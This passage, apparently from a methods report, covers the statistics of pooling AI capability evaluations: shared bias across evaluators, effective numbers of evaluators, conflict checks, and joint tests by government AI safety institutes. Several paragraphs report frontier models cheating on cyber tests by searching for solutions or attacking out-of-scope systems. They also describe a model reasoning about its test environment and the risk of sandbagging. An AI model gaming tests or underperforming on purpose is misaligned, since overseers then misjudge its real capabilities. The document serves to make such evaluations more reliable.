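| Do unmarried people have more cardiovascular disease? | Control variables chosen by 16 teams | 7 to 1 against an effect | 120,456 to 1 for an effect |
| Is adolescents' use of digital technology related to their well-being? | 1,667 specifications | 50 to 1 against an effect | 2.3 × 10⁷⁸ to 1 for an effect |

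In the football study, the conclusion still holds, but with less certainty. The estimated odds ratio is 1.24 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.39), compared with 1.27 (1.19 to 1.36) under the ordinary method. In the other two studies, counting the data repeatedly reverses the conclusion, although the point estimates hardly differ. Two evaluators who shared a few runs would not make an error anywhere near this large, but a dozen organisations that each reanalysed the same developer's logs could, and their agreement would look convincing.

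Bartoš and colleagues treat the overlap as complete even when teams drop or recode some of the data, because that gives the largest standard error and so prevents false confidence. They describe their method as the extreme case of Bom and Rachinger's 2020 correction for partly overlapping samples, such as those in economic studies that cover some of the same years. They also assume that the teams don't consult one another and that only the dataset connects them.

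## Shared errors and disagreement between evaluators

Evaluators can write their own tasks, keep their data separate and choose their priors independently, and still all be wrong in the same direction. If A and B both give an AI model too few tokens to finish long tasks, both will underestimate its success rate. The analyst can't correct this shared error by dividing out duplicated runs, because A and B have no runs in common.

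### An error that every evaluator makes

The private parameter δₘ, which allows for evaluator m's own test conditions, can be split into a part that all the evaluators have in common and a part that only one has. Evaluator m's estimate is then

yₘ = φ + b + uₘ + eₘ

Here φ is the AI model's true capability, on the log-odds scale and under agreed reference conditions. The *shared bias* b is an error that shifts all the evaluators' estimates in the same direction. The term uₘ is evaluator m's own bias, and eₘ is sampling noise from the limited number of tasks and attempts. Running more attempts reduces eₘ, and averaging over more evaluators reduces the effect of their individual biases uₘ, but neither reduces b.

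One source of b is agent software and test environments that evaluators share. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in tests run jointly by government institutes, two AI models ran into virtual machine faults on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved those tasks by other routes, but the faults may have lowered their success rates. Any evaluator who reused the same machines would get the same error.

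Weak elicitation has a similar effect. In that exercise, doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. But UK AISI warns that a limit that is ample for these two models could be too low for more capable ones. If all evaluators kept the old limit, they would all underestimate the next model.

Evaluators may also use the same automated grader, or graders that make similar mistakes. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes systematic biases in AI graders, such as a preference for longer answers and for outputs from models of their own family. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine AI judges from seven model families could tell if one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Using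 graders from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the correlation between the errors of Google's Gemini models.

Time horizons also depend on estimates of how long people need for the tasks, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. If the human times in a shared baseline are all twice what a skilled person needs, every horizon based on them is twice as long as it should be.

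The AI model can also cause a shared bias by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested attempted to cheat in cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs per model. These rates cover only detected attempts. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published capability results.

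METR (2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on how cheating is scored. Its standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which counted cheating attempts as failures, was 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and to over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Two evaluators who both missed the cheating could agree closely on an estimate more than twenty times the standard one. METR also thinks the prompts in the agent software and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators who use the same prompts and wording may share this error too.

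Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that models that underperform during testing could mislead safety assessments. Weak elicitation and faulty machines make b negative, while undetected cheating and lenient grading make it positive. These errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

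### How many independent evaluators there are

In an invented case, three evaluators estimate the same φ. The shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and the other errors, uₘ and eₘ together, have a standard deviation of 0.6 for each evaluator. The variance of the average of their estimates is

0.5² + 0.6²/3 = 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.37

so its standard error is 0.61. An analyst who forgot b would report 0.6/√3, or 0.35. If the average corresponds to a success rate of 60%, the 95% interval should run from 31% to 83%, but the analyst would give 43% to 75%.

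Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For n equally precise sources whose errors all have correlation ρ, that number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Each evaluator's total error variance is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, of which 0.25 is shared, so ρ is 0.25/0.61, or 0.41. The three evaluators are therefore equivalent to 3/1.82, or about 1.65, independent ones. As the number of evaluators grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2.44 here.

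| Evaluators (invented example) | Standard error if b is ignored | Actual standard error | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 2.41 |

However many evaluators join, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5, the standard deviation of the shared bias b. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits on precision as remarkably low. With a shared bias this large, a fourth organisation running the usual tests would add less information than an experiment that measured part of b.

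Researchers have calculated the effective number of independent evaluators for groups of AI judges, but apparently not for groups of evaluation organisations. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the last four added only 0.22. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, while GPT, Claude and Grok judges together were equivalent to only 1.41. The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but tended to make mistakes on the same items.

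These figures can't be used directly as the correlation between evaluators, because they measure whether judges are wrong about the same items, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average score. But some of the errors share a direction. In Kohli's test, wrong answers of "contradiction" made up 51% of the mistakes on the items that all nine judges got wrong, although "contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

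### What agreement can't reveal

Evaluators often take agreement as evidence that their methods work. But subtracting one estimate from another removes b:

y_A − y_B = (u_A − u_B) + (e_A − e_B)

Suppose three evaluators report log-odds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which correspond to success rates between 57% and 62%. If the shared bias b is zero, the true rate is probably about 60%. If b is −1 because all three used too small a token budget, it is about 80%. The estimates agree equally well in both cases. Adding more evaluators would make the estimate of φ + b more precise, but wouldn't show how much of that sum is capability (φ) and how much is bias.

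Kohli's judges show how misleading agreement can be. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with their average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

To learn about b, evaluators need to compare the usual test with a better one. They could rerun some tasks with ten times the token budget, or have people regrade a sample of transcripts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. UK AISI's statistical framework can estimate the effect of using an automated grader instead of a human one while estimating the AI model's performance. Each comparison reveals only part of b. For example, regrading by hand would correct for a lenient grader but would not show that the agent had too few tokens.

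Standardising methods can turn separate biases into a shared one. Suppose three evaluators use different setups, each with an independent bias whose standard deviation is 0.5. Together, those biases contribute 0.29 to the standard error of the average. If all three evaluators adopt one of these setups, their results will agree more closely, but the shared bias will contribute 0.5. Standardising still makes sense if the common setup is clearly better than the ones it replaces, but it makes less sense if the aim is only to bring the results closer together.

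### Making the shared bias a link parameter

Whether prior removal still works when evaluators share an error depends on what their submodels contain.

If every submodel includes b, the same step works as long as both φ and b are link parameters. The evaluators' results are then conditionally independent given φ and b together, and the melded posterior is

p_meld(φ, b | Y₁, …, Y_M) ∝ p_pool(φ, b) × ∏ [pₘ(φ, b | Yₘ) / pₘ(φ, b)]

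The analyst then averages over b to get the distribution of φ. In the invented example with three evaluators and a flat prior on φ, this gives the correct standard error of 0.61. The parameter b must mean the same thing in every submodel. If A's b is the effect of a lenient grader and B's b is the effect of a small budget, linking them would be as wrong as pooling two different definitions of φ.

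An analyst who removes only the prior on φ gets a standard error of 0.45. This happens if each evaluator averages over b and publishes evidence about φ alone, because multiplying those results treats the shared bias as three independent biases. It also happens if the evaluators publish joint posteriors and the analyst multiplies them but divides by the priors on φ alone. The product then contains three copies of the prior on b, which cuts the variance of b to a third. With a hundred evaluators, either mistake would give a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.50.

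No division can help if the evaluators assumed that b was zero. Their submodels then have no prior on b to remove, and their likelihoods attribute the whole shared error to capability. The analyst has to add a bias model. If b shifts every evaluator's log-odds by the same amount, and Lₘ is evaluator m's published likelihood, the corrected posterior is

p(φ | Y₁, …, Y_M) ∝ p_pool(φ) × ∫ p(b) ∏ Lₘ(φ + b) db

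A result that an evaluator took as evidence for a capability of φ + b could equally have come from a capability of φ with a bias of b. The integral averages over the possible values of b. The formula doesn't suit errors that affect some tasks much more than others, such as errors caused by a tight token limit.

Correcting for a shared error b can lower the estimate of a model's capability without any new evidence about the model. Evaluators A and B both started from Beta(2,8) and together saw 21 successes in 35 attempts. Without b, there is a 56% chance that the success rate exceeds 50%. If the analyst adds a b centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 20%, because the tests become weaker evidence and the prior on the success rate, which favours low capability, has more influence. If the analyst thinks the tests probably understate capability and centres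 b on −0.5, the chance is about 40%. The prior on b should therefore reflect the direction of the suspected error as well as its size.

That prior has to come from outside the evaluators' ordinary results. For the three evaluators whose average corresponds to 60%, with a flat prior on φ, the chance that φ exceeds 50% is 88% if b is zero, but falls to 83%, 75% and 65% as the standard deviation of b rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The abstract of *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* warns that a combined distribution can be quite sensitive in this way.

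When nobody can defend a single prior on b, the analyst can report the range of results across priors, here 65% to 83%. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds of this kind over a set of priors. Its method assumes that tasks are independent and run in fresh sessions, so it doesn't suit long agentic attacks, but an analyst could use a set of priors with other statistical models.

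### Checking for conflict

When evaluators disagree, at least one evaluator's model is probably wrong. The analyst should check for disagreement after removing the priors, because a common prior pulls the posteriors together and can hide it.

In another invented case, A sees 8 successes in 10 attempts and B sees 3 in 10. Both start from Beta(2,8), so their posterior means are 50% and 25%, half as far apart as the observed rates of 80% and 30%. Different priors can also make evaluators appear to disagree when their observed rates match. In the earlier example, A started from Beta(2,8) and B from Beta(4,4), and both saw a 60% success rate, but their posterior means were 47% and 57%.

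*Node-splitting* tests whether two bodies of evidence agree about a quantity that they share. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, set out a general version. The analyst replaces φ with two copies, φ_A and φ_B, and estimates each from one evaluator's data. Each copy gets a reference prior that should have little influence, usually a Jeffreys prior, which for a success rate is Beta(½,½). The conflict p-value is

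c = 2 × min[P(φ_A > φ_B), P(φ_A < φ_B)]

A small c means the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. For results of 8 in 10 and 3 in 10, c is about 0.02. The same calculation on the two published posteriors gives 0.09, so an analyst who skipped prior removal might not have flagged the conflict.

Presanis and colleagues used twelve data sources to estimate HIV among women in prenatal clinics. Through node-splitting, they found that two sources conflicted with the rest, one on the share of women who injected drugs and one on how common HIV was among those women. Their second example compares two groups of evidence about the number of people with symptoms in the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic. They found a conflict for children but not for adults, because one group's estimates for adults were too uncertain to reveal one. Evaluators who make few attempts can also seem to agree because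 their estimates are too uncertain. A standard measure of fit did not detect the influenza conflict, which had instead pushed one of the influenza model's parameters into an implausibly low range.

Ten evaluators form 45 possible pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms on average even if there were no conflicts. *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework* (2017) adjusts for making many comparisons at once. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) points out that node-splitting can locate a conflict but doesn't use statistics that could better characterise it. The paper adds measures that target particular departures from the model, and suggests that unaccounted biases in some data sources may cause conflicts. But no comparison between evaluators can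 detect b, because b affects φ_A and φ_B equally.

### Pooling evaluators who disagree

Goudie and colleagues advise against melding when there is substantial conflict, and an extreme, invented example shows why. Suppose A's evidence is centred on log-odds of −2 (a 12% success rate) and B's on 2 (88%), each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Melding them with a flat prior gives an estimate of 50%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 67%. But A's own interval ends at 27% and B's starts at 73%, so melding puts 95% probability on a range that both sets of tests make very unlikely. Melding relies on the assumption that both submodels are right, and under that assumption the best available explanation is that the true rate is near 50% and both sets of results landed far from it by extraordinary chance.

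It is better to find out why the evaluators disagree. Presanis and colleagues suggest leaving out a source, allowing extra variation, or modelling the bias explicitly, depending on the cause.

A *random-effects model* allows extra variation by treating the evaluators' own biases as draws from a common distribution:

uₘ ~ Normal(0, σᵤ²)

Evaluator m's estimate gets a weight proportional to 1/(σᵤ² + sₘ²), where sₘ is the standard deviation of its sampling noise. When the evaluators disagree by more than sampling noise can explain, the estimate of σᵤ rises and the pooled interval widens. For A and B at 12% and 88%, a simple version gives an interval from about 2% to 98%, so the two evaluations don't settle the question. Two or three evaluators provide very little information about σᵤ, so its prior matters a lot. In a melded version, σᵤ would be another link parameter, because every evaluator's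 results provide information about it.

A random-effects model also assumes that the evaluators' errors average out to zero. If B found the right tools and A didn't, A's error goes in one direction only, and an average of the two results would understate what the AI model can do. If the AI model cheated in B's evaluation, the average would overstate what it can do. The only way to tell which of these happened is to read the transcripts.

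*Cutting feedback* suits a case where the analyst trusts one evaluator and doubts another. Suppose people graded A's runs by hand, while B used an untested automated grader and has a private parameter ψ_B for its leniency. The analyst estimates φ from A's results alone, then uses that estimate to learn about B's grader:

p_cut(φ, ψ_B | Y_A, Y_B) = p(φ | Y_A) × p(ψ_B | φ, Y_B)

In ordinary Bayesian inference, B's results would also change the estimate of φ. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) describes how this feedback lets an error in one module distort the conclusions about both. With a cut, information flows from A to B but not from B to A. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) extends this method to larger networks of submodels, where it is harder to tell which submodels influence which others.

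The drawback of a cut is that B's tests no longer contribute to the estimate of φ. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, note that when the suspect module is only slightly wrong, a cut can greatly increase uncertainty without removing much bias. They propose a compromise between the cut posterior and the ordinary one, and prove under general conditions that it is more accurate than the cut posterior by their measure of risk. A cut also does not correct an error that the trusted evaluator shares. If A's token budget was too small as well, A's estimate of φ would still be too low, and the analyst might blame B's grader for a difference that A's error caused.

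### Joint tests by government institutes

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a joint test by the US, UK and Singapore government institutes. In October and November 2024, each institute ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. They recorded their choices, met weekly and compared results. The aim was to study methods, so it didn't matter that the tests were too easy to separate strong models.

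| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the US and Singapore used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared code and logs, and traced the difference to how their software extracted answers and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After they fixed both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

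Correcting the error reduced the standard deviation of the three mathematics scores from 0.56 to 0.21 on the log-odds scale. Before the correction, the institutes' own biases were therefore nearly as large as the invented 0.6, even though the test was school arithmetic with published answers. The institutes noticed the error because only one score was low. If all three had used the same faulty code, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look for an error.

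The reading test raises a different problem because the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The US team spent extra time improving its prompt and got a score 9.4 points higher than the UK team's, a gap more than ten times the uncertainty either team reported. Averaging the three scores would give about 78, almost five points below the US score. For a dangerous capability, the highest score would usually be the best guide to what the model can do, unless the testers had tuned the prompt to the test questions.

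The network's third exercise, on AI agents, involved eight countries and the European Commission. In the cyber part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-source models on two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The teams started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task, and each then varied different settings. They analysed the results with HiBayES, the hierarchical framework by Luettgau and colleagues.

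Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The same standard setting can therefore create a shared bias for one AI model and none for another, so evaluators who measure b on an old model can't assume it will be the same for a new one.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, in nine languages. It also compared two AI judges with human annotators. The judges disagreed with the annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators could refer to the AI judges' assessments. If some annotators deferred to them, the true rates of disagreement would be higher. Singapore ran the main tests for this part, while the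 other participants contributed tasks, translations, annotations and some additional variations. An analyst pooling the main results should therefore count them as one submodel, even though several countries took part.
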